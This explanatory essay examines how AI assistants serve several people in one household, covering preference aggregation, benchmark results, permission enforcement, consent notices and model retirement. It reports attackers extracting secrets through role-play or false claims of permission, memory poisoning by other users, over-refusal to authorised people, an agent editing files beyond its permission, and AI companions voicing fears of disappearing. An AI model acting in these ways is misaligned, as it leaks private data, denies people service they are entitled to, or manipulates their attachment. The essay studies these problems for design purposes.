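Suppose the example household has agreed that the father decides what the assistant may tell others about him, the daughter manages the subscription, and the boy chooses how the assistant helps with his homework. The assistant might still not keep to this agreement, because developers have built most assistants to serve one person. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this the "single-user assumption" in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, which reviews 58 studies of what happens when other people become involved with such an assistant.

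The assumption starts with the format of a chat. Before a model receives a conversation, software labels each piece of text with a role, usually "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the human and "assistant" for the model's replies. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that when several people take part, their words generally all go under "user", with their names written into the text. The father's name is then only part of the text, so if someone else claims to be him, the model has to judge from context whether to believe it. A kitchen speaker also has to identify who is talking, and Chen and colleagues describe assistants that mistook a similar-sounding person for the main user.

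Training reinforces the habit because it usually reduces people's preferences to a single reward score. A reply that pleases the daughter and upsets her father gets one score, roughly what an average user would give it, so the model learns little about whose preference should count for more. Developers publish rankings of whose instructions take priority, but ranking a business above its users doesn't distinguish between those users.

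### A formula for serving several people

Yang and colleagues set out what an assistant with several principals should be trying to do. For each possible action *a*, such as a reply or an alert, each person has a utility *U*, a number for how well the action serves them, and a weight *w* for how much they count. The assistant should choose the action with the highest weighted total:

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*)

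The assistant may not break a hard rule, however high the total from doing so. A precedence rule forbids putting someone's request ahead of a conflicting one from a person with more authority. An access rule forbids revealing private information to anyone the policy hasn't authorised.

Suppose that by nine in the evening the father hasn't confirmed that he took his tablets. The assistant can remind him again or alert his daughter. These invented scores, out of 10, show how each of them feels about the two options:

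| | Father's utility | Daughter's utility | Total with equal weights (0.5 each) | Total with 0.3 for him and 0.7 for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind him again | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Alert his daughter | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

With equal weights, the assistant reminds him. When her weight passes 0.6, as it does in the second set, the assistant alerts her instead, although neither of them has changed their mind. If an access rule bars alerts about his tablets without his agreement, the assistant reminds him whatever the weights are.

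The formula doesn't determine who sets the weights, which Yang and colleagues describe as "externally specified". In a home, the developer probably sets them, or the account holder does if the developer gives her a control. The formula also doesn't determine who writes the hard rules or how to compare his 9 with her 8. Doubling all his scores has the same effect as doubling his weight. A developer that adopts the formula still has to decide who is in charge, and could easily do so without noticing, for instance by leaving all the weights equal.

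### Why people might exaggerate

People who know how the assistant uses their scores also have a reason to misreport them. With the daughter's weight at 0.7, her alert wins by 6.5 to 5.5. If the father claims that a reminder is worth 10 to him and an alert 0, the reminder wins by 5.8 to 5.6. If she then exaggerates too, the alert wins by 7 to 3. When both exaggerate, the assistant can tell which option each prefers but not how strongly, so the person with the greater weight always wins.

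*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in general. It starts from the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a robot helps a person while learning what that person wants. The person and the robot share a goal, so the person has every reason to be honest. When the robot helps several people, it pursues their combined good while each of them pursues their own.

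They then applied a theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. They call a rule "straightforward" if each person has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. If people care far more about what the robot does later than about the actions from which it learns their preferences, the only straightforward rules that don't involve chance either limit the robot to two outcomes or let one person choose. The choice about the tablets has two outcomes, so a simple vote would give nobody a reason to lie. But it would ignore how much the father minds, and two voters can tie. If the assistant could also ask the carer to ring him, someone might again have a reason to lie unless one person had the final say.

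In a second paper later that year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proposed a partial remedy, learning from actions that have real consequences for the people who take them. If the father asks for a reminder every ten minutes to show how much he values them, he has to sit through the reminders. In one example, three people vote on three options, and the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when the voters care as much about the direct consequences of voting as about what the robot does afterwards. They contrast this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter messages in 2016. Pranksters got it to make racist remarks within 24 hours by sending messages that had no real consequences for themselves.

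This would work better for reminders, which come up every day, than for change B, because nobody in the house can demonstrate a preference for a model they haven't tried. It also assumes that people act consistently on what they want, and the father may not on a bad day.

### Muses-Bench

A family that has settled its weights and rules needs a model that follows them. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on this with Muses-Bench, a benchmark of three tasks in imaginary workplaces:

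- In the instruction task, between two and ten people with different levels of authority make requests, some of which conflict. For example, a chief executive halts a project that an engineer wants to continue. The model has to choose which requests to accept. In a separate set of cases, it has to carry them out, and a program checks details such as the length of a report.
- For access control, the model guards a secret and has a list of the people who may see it. Others try to get it by claiming permission, applying pressure or playing a role.
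- In the scheduling task, the model must find a meeting time that suits everyone who has to attend, sometimes by asking people for constraints they haven't mentioned.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the best average, 90.5 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 87.0, against 56.6 for the older and smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. But GPT-5.2 averaged only 72.1, below the older GPT-5.1's 78.9, largely because it was much worse at choosing which requests to accept. A developer who replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2, as in change B, might have made the assistant worse at respecting who was in charge, even if it improved at most other things.

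Nearly all the models were less accurate when people's requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol met 94.2 per cent of the checks on its work when requests were compatible and 86.8 per cent when they conflicted. GLM-5.3 lost only three percentage points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 per cent to 62. Disagreement between users may not explain the whole drop. In a follow-up with four models, the researchers removed everyone except a person with the highest authority. Two of the models did better, one hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse.

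The scheduling task gives clearer evidence that separate users are the difficulty. The researchers kept the same participants and constraints but had a single organiser speak for everyone. All four models they tested this way succeeded more often, by 15 to 32 percentage points.

Privacy tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score, which measures how well a model avoids leaks to unauthorised people, fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A model that at first refuses to tell the daughter what her father said might reveal it if she keeps asking. Some models protected secrets partly by being unhelpful. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but gave authorised people the information they were entitled to only about 60 per cent of the time, so in the invented household it might withhold the carer's schedule from the carer as well as from a stranger.

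These results are only a rough guide to how an assistant would perform in a home. The companies, staff and secrets were all synthetic, and another AI model played the staff in two of the tasks. When a weaker model played them, success at scheduling fell by 3 to 28 points. Human raters found a sample of 60 cases plausible, but they were judging how well the cases resembled organisations rather than families.

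The designers also fixed everyone's authority and told the models what it was. Yang and colleagues call their hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation", and want real assistants to follow an explicit authority policy that users can contest. In a home, authority depends on the subject and sometimes on the day. The daughter outranks her father on the subscription but not on decisions about who hears his worries. Nobody gives the assistant a list of who decides what, so it may guess from people's roles. When the researchers gave the most junior employee the highest authority and told the models so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, though three other models were unaffected. A model with a similar bias might side with the daughter over her father because she sounds like the person in charge.

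### Changes through shared memory

Muses-Bench doesn't test long-term memory, which everyone in a shared home can affect. Some of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed found that people other than the owner could change an assistant's later behaviour through what they left in its shared memory, sometimes with only ordinary-looking messages. In other studies, assistants attributed one person's history to another, or kept information available to other users after someone had tried to delete it.

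Administrator controls, which usually give one person power over a home device, therefore don't show everyone who can change a shared assistant. If the father complains that the assistant has changed, the daughter may find every setting as she left it. She can't tell which remark caused the change unless the developer has recorded where each memory came from.

Chen and colleagues counted 118 instances of risk in the 58 studies. Only six concerned households and seven concerned care; the rest came from offices and other settings. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118. These are counts of what researchers have written about, so they don't measure how often such things happen. Chen and colleagues also found no demonstrated method that reliably turns several people's preferences into a workable and fair final plan.

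### Enforcing permissions outside the model

If a model can't reliably remember who may know what, a developer can take that job away from it. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, propose surrounding the model with software that handles permissions in four steps:

1. Ordinary code looks up what each person may see, before any model runs.
2. A planning step decides how to treat each request, for instance by granting it or by refusing and offering other help.
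3. A separate copy of the model answers each person without seeing the others' conversations, so one user can't slip instructions into another's.
4. More code checks every reply for protected information and replaces any reply that contains it with a refusal.

The system leaked nothing to unauthorised people when tested with four models on the access task from Muses-Bench. It was also more helpful to authorised people. DeepSeek's success rate with them rose from about 60 to 99 per cent. A small GPT model's rate rose from 26 to 59 per cent, so it still left many legitimate requests unanswered.

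The perfect privacy score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fan and colleagues gave the software the permissions and the exact protected strings in advance. The software's last step searches replies for those strings, and the test counts a leak when it finds one of them, so a working filter could hardly fail. Secrets at home seldom have a fixed wording. If the father tells the assistant that he is frightened of going into care, it could reveal this to his daughter by suggesting that she reassure him about the future. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that rewording can defeat this kind of filter.

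In the instruction task, the software ran the same kind of automatic checks that the benchmark uses for scoring and let the model revise its answer, which probably explains part of the improvement there. The users were simulated, one model played all the attackers, and Fan and colleagues left out the scheduling task. The system processed about five times as much text as the standard set-up, which a developer would have to pay for, but it was slightly faster because the separate copies ran at the same time.

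Keeping permissions outside the model still seems right, since code can enforce a clear rule every time and a model may not. But the code would enforce the rule whoever wrote it. If the daughter controls the permissions and authorises herself to receive reports of her father's conversations, as in change C, Harness-MU would reliably enforce her decision, even if he would have refused.

### A prototype for families

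Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, designed an assistant for homes with children, older people and neurodivergent people. Their app recognises users from five short voice recordings, adapts its language to each user and offers three levels of independence, from manual to autonomous. Although it recognises children as separate users, it sends parents a daily report on their children's use.

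In one trial, four family members made conflicting requests at midnight. A child wanted noisy play, another person wanted to celebrate, a third wanted quiet, and an older relative wanted everything switched off. Chandra and Navneet judged that their assistant gave all four a reasonable answer. The study's 36 users, from three families, rated the app 4.2 out of 5 on average.

That is encouraging for a prototype, but the evidence is limited. Three families can't represent households in general, and satisfied users may not know what the assistant has told the others. Most of the evaluation used synthetic data, and an AI judge scored the replies. When the judge returned no usable score, a fallback formula gave the reply at least 60 out of 100 for trust and safety. The paper's headline results are also inconsistent. The abstract gives the assistant 90 per cent for fairness and a rival design 85,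 while the introduction gives 82 and 61.

The participants' complaints about multi-user assistants are more useful than the scores. An older adult didn't know why the assistant had helped a grandson with his game instead of giving a medication reminder. A child was embarrassed when it answered a private question aloud. Another participant said, "My sister keeps changing the settings", and wanted a way to lock their own settings.

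Such a lock would let the father refuse changes to settings that affect only him, such as how slowly the assistant speaks to him. It would be harder to apply to settings that everyone in the kitchen shares. It also wouldn't stop the developer from replacing the model with one that might handle the same settings differently.

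## Who should be asked, told or able to refuse, by kind of change

A household needs different rules for different kinds of change to its assistant. Hardly anyone would want a family vote on every security patch, or want a daughter to turn on reports of her father's conversations as casually as she changes the speaker's volume. Who should be asked, told or able to refuse depends mostly on how urgent the change is, how much harm a delay would do, whether anyone can undo it, and who loses by it.

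Urgency matters because asking people takes time. In change A, the overnight security patch, an attacker could use that time to read the family's calendar. But a company can also avoid awkward questions by calling a commercial change a safety fix. OpenAI, for instance, promises businesses notice before it retires a model they build on, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and OpenAI judges when they do. The exception is reasonable, but customers can't check whether OpenAI applies it too broadly.

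Separating the urgent part of a change from the rest would help. In change B, the developer brings in a brisker model that no longer discusses the father's medicines. If the old model has been giving wrong doses, the developer can block those answers overnight with a filter or a new standing instruction, and still give a month's notice of the brisker manner. A developer that wants to make the whole change at once should have to explain why.

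A change, such as correcting the time of tomorrow's haircut, can be urgent even if missing the deadline would do little harm. People exaggerate the harm of delay by comparing the worst possible result of waiting with the usual harm of acting. In change C, the reports of conversations, the daughter can cite the danger of a missed tablet and leave out that her father might stop confiding in anyone. A fair comparison includes the harm the change itself may do and how likely each outcome is.

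If people can undo a change, a mistake does less harm and they need less discussion beforehand. Developers can overstate how reversible a change is, too. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o in April 2025, but that didn't take back the advice people had already received. Reversibility should be judged by whether the person affected can recover what they lost. Change C is hardly reversible by that test, since the daughter can switch off the reports in a second but can't forget what she has read.

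People also have a stronger claim to a say when they bear a loss that the decider doesn't. Companies can hide such losses in averages. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, it noted that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. The figure was probably low partly because free users had already lost the option, and it doesn't measure how much each remaining user would lose. People can also abuse this principle by claiming to speak for whoever has most at stake. The developer in change B and the daughter in change C can both say that they are protecting the father.

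If a change is urgent and delay would do harm, the decider has reason to act before asking, but should still tell people afterwards. If a change could cause a loss that is hard to undo and falls mainly on one person, the decider should ask that person first. A right to refuse works best when refusing affects few other people, so it suits the reports in change C better than the patch in change A.

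### The three changes, person by person

The table applies these features, and the arguments for each claimant, to the invented household. A letter means the arguments support giving that person that power over that change. A question mark means the arguments still conflict.

| | Decide | Refuse | Be consulted | Be notified | Leave | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A, B | C | – | – | – | – |
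| Daughter (account holder) | C? | B? | B | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Carer (daily user) | – | C? | B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Father (daily user and dependent) | – | B?, C? | B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Son (child) | – | C? | B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

For change B, consulting the household mostly means the developer tests the new model with people in similar positions, including people with dementia, and delays the release if the tests go badly.

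The arguments support the same conclusions about change A and much of change B. The developer may issue the patch without asking, but everyone who uses the assistant should be told about it afterwards. The developer may also choose which models it runs, but users should be told about a new model in time to prepare.

They conflict on whether the household can delay change B. Each old version costs the developer money to keep, and the father may need months to learn a new routine. A delay with a fixed end would address most of both concerns, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to keep the old model permanently.

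In change C, the developer can refuse to offer secret reports, whatever the daughter wants. On the father's clear days, his refusal is final. On other days, the reports should stay off unless he agreed to them while he was able to decide, because they are so hard to undo. An immediate danger, such as a caller persuading him to empty his bank account, would justify an alert about that danger.

The weight of the son's objection depends on his age and how specific the danger is. The carer may be afraid to object, so the product should leave her words out of the reports unless she agrees to include them.

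### What people take in from a notice

Nearly all the arguments support notifying people, but many people don't read notices. *Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates* (2024) reports that almost 60 per cent of users scarcely read the information that comes with updates. *Quantifying Users' Beliefs about Software Updates* (2018) groups people's reasons for skipping an update into its cost, whether it seems necessary, and the risk that it will cause problems. If households had to approve every patch, many would probably stay exposed because nobody got round to approving them.

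Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, tested ways of getting people to understand what they agree to. They asked 293 parents to imagine that their young child wanted to use a learning app. The parents saw the app's privacy policy in one of six formats, then took a six-question quiz that required at least five correct answers to pass. The pass rate was 17.4 per cent among parents who saw plain text, who spent a median of ten seconds on the policy. It was 41.7 per cent among those who saw the text followed by seven illustrated slides, each on screen for at least five seconds. The groups were small, and the slides weren't reliably better than plain text after a correction for multiple comparisons.

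Understanding the policy made almost no difference to whether parents agreed to it. In the groups where parents could consent whatever their quiz score, 97.3 per cent of those who failed consented, compared with 96.9 per cent of those who passed. Parents also misjudged how well they understood the terms. About 81 per cent of the plain-text group felt that they understood them. In three other groups, parents who failed went over the material again and retook the quiz. Two-thirds improved their score, but only about a quarter passed.

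About three-quarters of the people who began the study dropped out, mostly near the start, and those who stayed were judging an app their family didn't yet use. People may pay more attention when told that their own assistant will stop discussing tablets. Even so, a click seems poor evidence that someone has understood a change. Before the daughter turns on the reports in change C, the developer could ask her one question, such as whether the carer's words will appear in them, and explain the answer if she gets it wrong.

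Other formats may make notices easier to read. *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (Soneji, Panda and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people about short summaries of companies' terms. Most reported understanding them, and respondents judged that about two-thirds of the cases favoured the provider. The parents' results give some reason to doubt reported understanding. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) tested a policy presented as a story that unfolds as the reader scrolls. Readers understood it about as well as other formats and had a clearly better experience with it.

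More notices also tire people more. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, 17.4 per cent of the plain-text group found the process a burden, compared with 43.6 per cent of a group that had timed sections, explanations and a possible second quiz.

Yet many people want to know about changes. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, surveyed 109 users about the standing instructions developers give their models. About 89 per cent wanted to see something of these instructions in at least some situations, and 55 per cent wanted to be told when the system changed. About 79 per cent wanted some influence over the instructions, but only 8 per cent wanted to edit them freely. Most also accepted that publishing the instructions could create security risks. People probably ask for more information in a survey than they would read at home.

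Developers could reduce fatigue by interrupting people only when a change takes away something they use or lets someone new see what they say. Other changes could go in a log for those who want to read it. Neumann and colleagues recommend logs that record what changed, why, who approved it and how to reverse it.

The company xAI already publishes some of the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, so outsiders can track changes to them. In July 2025, after Grok produced hate speech, xAI removed an instruction about making politically incorrect claims and added a similar one three days later. Few families would read a record of these changes, but a journalist or a consumer group might, and could warn them.

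### Designing an ending

A notice that an assistant is about to end needs more care than most other notices. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied how people's relationships with AI companions end, using posts from five Reddit communities. They used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to be about endings, then closely analysed about 800 of them.

People who believed they could reverse the loss often got stuck trying. They reloaded old conversations or moved the companion to another service, and one described being addicted to "this cyclical sequence of pain". Those who saw the loss as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on, and those who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure most easily. People who are ready to leave are more likely to end a relationship, so ending it may not have caused the closure. The posts also include only what people were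 willing to write in public.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that companies assess how a change will affect users before making it, let people export their records, and run the old and new models side by side for a while. They also propose "sunset modes", in which the companion mentions the coming change in conversation. Nobody has yet tested whether these designs help.

A sunset mode could suit the father better than an email, because he already talks to the assistant every morning. For a month, it could tell him that it will stop discussing his tablets on 1 March, and that the carer or the pharmacist can help instead. The wording should be plain, because an assistant that pleaded with him would make the change harder. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* reports that some AI companions voiced fears of disappearing, and that such displays of vulnerability often deepened people's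 attachment.

OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 very differently in March 2026. According to OpenAI, conversations that had used the old model automatically continued on a newer one. That is convenient for someone halfway through a spreadsheet, but someone who talked to GPT-5.1 for company might find that its manner had changed mid-conversation and not know why.

The Reddit study also suggests that some people will wait for the old model if a company hints that it may roll back the change, so a grace period should have a definite last day.

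### How long to keep the old version

Developers already give businesses much of the notice that households want. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it removes a generally available model from its API, the service through which other companies build on its models. It hasn't always kept that promise. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from the API, and gave no reason. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

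OpenAI let business and educational customers keep GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after other ChatGPT users lost it. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that administrators in workplaces and schools can turn on older models that remain available during a transition. Businesses need time to test their software on a new model, and so does the father, who has no technical staff to help him.

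Notice to businesses may not reach households. Before retiring a model, Anthropic emails the customers who are using it through the API. If the family's assistant runs on Claude under another company's brand, the daughter will hear about the change only if that company tells her.

Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, should not be retired before 9 November 2027. If the seller of a household assistant gave a similar date, the daughter would have some idea of how long her father's routine would last before she bought it.

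The main objection to keeping old models available is cost. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the cost and complexity of keeping models public rise roughly in line with the number of models offered. A reader questioned this in a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, because a model that few people use needs little computing power, though setting it up may still take work. Anthropic has made one exception. Claude Opus 3 remains available to paying users after its official retirement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

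Cost is a better argument against keeping a model forever than against a short grace period. OpenAI will have kept GPT-4o running in its API for 11 months after removing it from ChatGPT, so ChatGPT subscribers were asking for a model the company still ran for others, though making it work with ChatGPT's memory and safety systems would still have cost money. A grace period of 60 days for households, the minimum Anthropic gives its API customers, seems a modest request. A company that sells its assistant for dementia care should allow longer.

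Security is a more serious objection. A developer can often fix a flaw in the surrounding software for both the old and new models, but fixing a weakness in the old model itself may require replacing it. The grace period should therefore end early if the old model becomes dangerous, and the developer should explain why.

A rollback is possible only if the developer has kept the old version. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make past models public again at some point. Preserving the weights is cheap and worth doing, but someone who misses an old model could spend years waiting because of that hope.

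Members of a household may want different versions. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, some people welcomed GPT-5, and one wrote that a companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". If each person had a profile, the father could stay on the old model for two months while his grandson moved to the new one. On a speaker without profiles, the household would have to choose one version, and the father's greater difficulty in adapting is a good reason to keep the old one for those two months. Going back to an old model wouldn't remove what the new one had added to the household's shared memory, so a proper rollback would have to restore the earlier memory too.

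### Changing settings by agreement

Some people negotiate changes with the assistant itself. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. The women often let their agents suggest changes but kept the final decision. One deleted much of her standing instructions at her agent's urging, but kept the right to step in when it made mistakes. Another let hers order takeaway but confirmed each order herself. A third took away her agent's permission to edit files only after it had altered some on her computer.

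Nine of the ten described their agents as romantic partners, and the study concerns bargaining between one person and an agent, so it offers little evidence of how a father and daughter would reach agreement. It does show a risk that an agent could sway its user's decision. One woman who didn't want a camera in her home might have considered one that didn't face her if her agent had pressed for it. If a household assistant argued for the reports in change C, it would be arguing to use the father's private conversations, and the daughter might mistake its argument for neutral advice.

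The researchers' other work is more useful for shared homes. They inspected the code of 12 open-source projects, mostly companions and assistants, and found large differences in what happens when a user sets a limit. In a program called Sentient, the code itself holds back notifications during quiet hours. Another program, GAIA, only instructs the model not to repeat offers the user has declined, so a refusal lasts only as long as the model follows that instruction. Users can't tell which kind of limit they have by talking to the assistant. The researchers read the code but didn't run it, and commercial assistants may differ.

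If the father refuses the reports, the developer should store his refusal as a rule in code, and the daughter's password shouldn't be enough to remove it. Feng and colleagues also argue that people should always be able to inspect and correct what an agent records about them, even if they choose not to read the rest. In a shared home, each person would need to see only their own records, or the daughter could read about her father's worries while checking hers.

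### Reaching people who have no account

Emails and pop-ups go to the daughter, but a spoken message from the kitchen speaker could reach the others without anyone opening an account. The assistant could give the message when the father usually asks about his tablets, repeat it on several days, and explain the change again whenever he asks. A printed card beside the speaker would help when he forgets.

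The drawback is privacy, since a visitor who hears a message about the father's tablets also learns about his health. The assistant can avoid this by announcing only that it will soon stop answering questions about medicines, without mentioning whose medicines or why. This doesn't require collecting anyone's voiceprint.

A carer can do more than a speaker, because she can pick a good moment and see whether the father has understood. But most of the parents Ma and colleagues tested didn't understand terms about a child's data, so a responsible adult who is given a notice may not explain it correctly. The carer needs a version of the notice short enough to read aloud, with advice on what the father can do instead, and her employer should pay her for the time. She is a poor choice for telling him about change C, because the daughter employs her and could ask her to keep quiet.

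The father could instead name an advocate, perhaps his brother or an old friend, while he is still able to choose one. The developer would tell the advocate about any change that took away something the father used or shared what he said, and the advocate could ask for a delay or challenge the change for him. When others must decide about serious medical treatment or a long-term move for people who lack capacity, England provides independent advocates for some of those who have no suitable friend or relative to consult. An update to an assistant rarely justifies a paid professional, so a volunteer the father trusts is more realistic.

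Having an advocate also raises privacy and cost concerns, which seem manageable. The advocate needs to know that the reports are on or that the assistant no longer discusses medicines, and can be told this without seeing any conversations. Storing a second email address costs almost nothing. Answering advocates' questions requires staff, so companies might offer the full service only with products they sell for care.

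The boy could likewise name an adult outside the home, such as an aunt. His mother would normally know about the choice, but he may need someone else to turn to if the danger is at home. The developer should let only the father, or someone with legal authority over that decision, remove his advocate. Otherwise the daughter could do it from the settings page on the same evening she turned on the reports.
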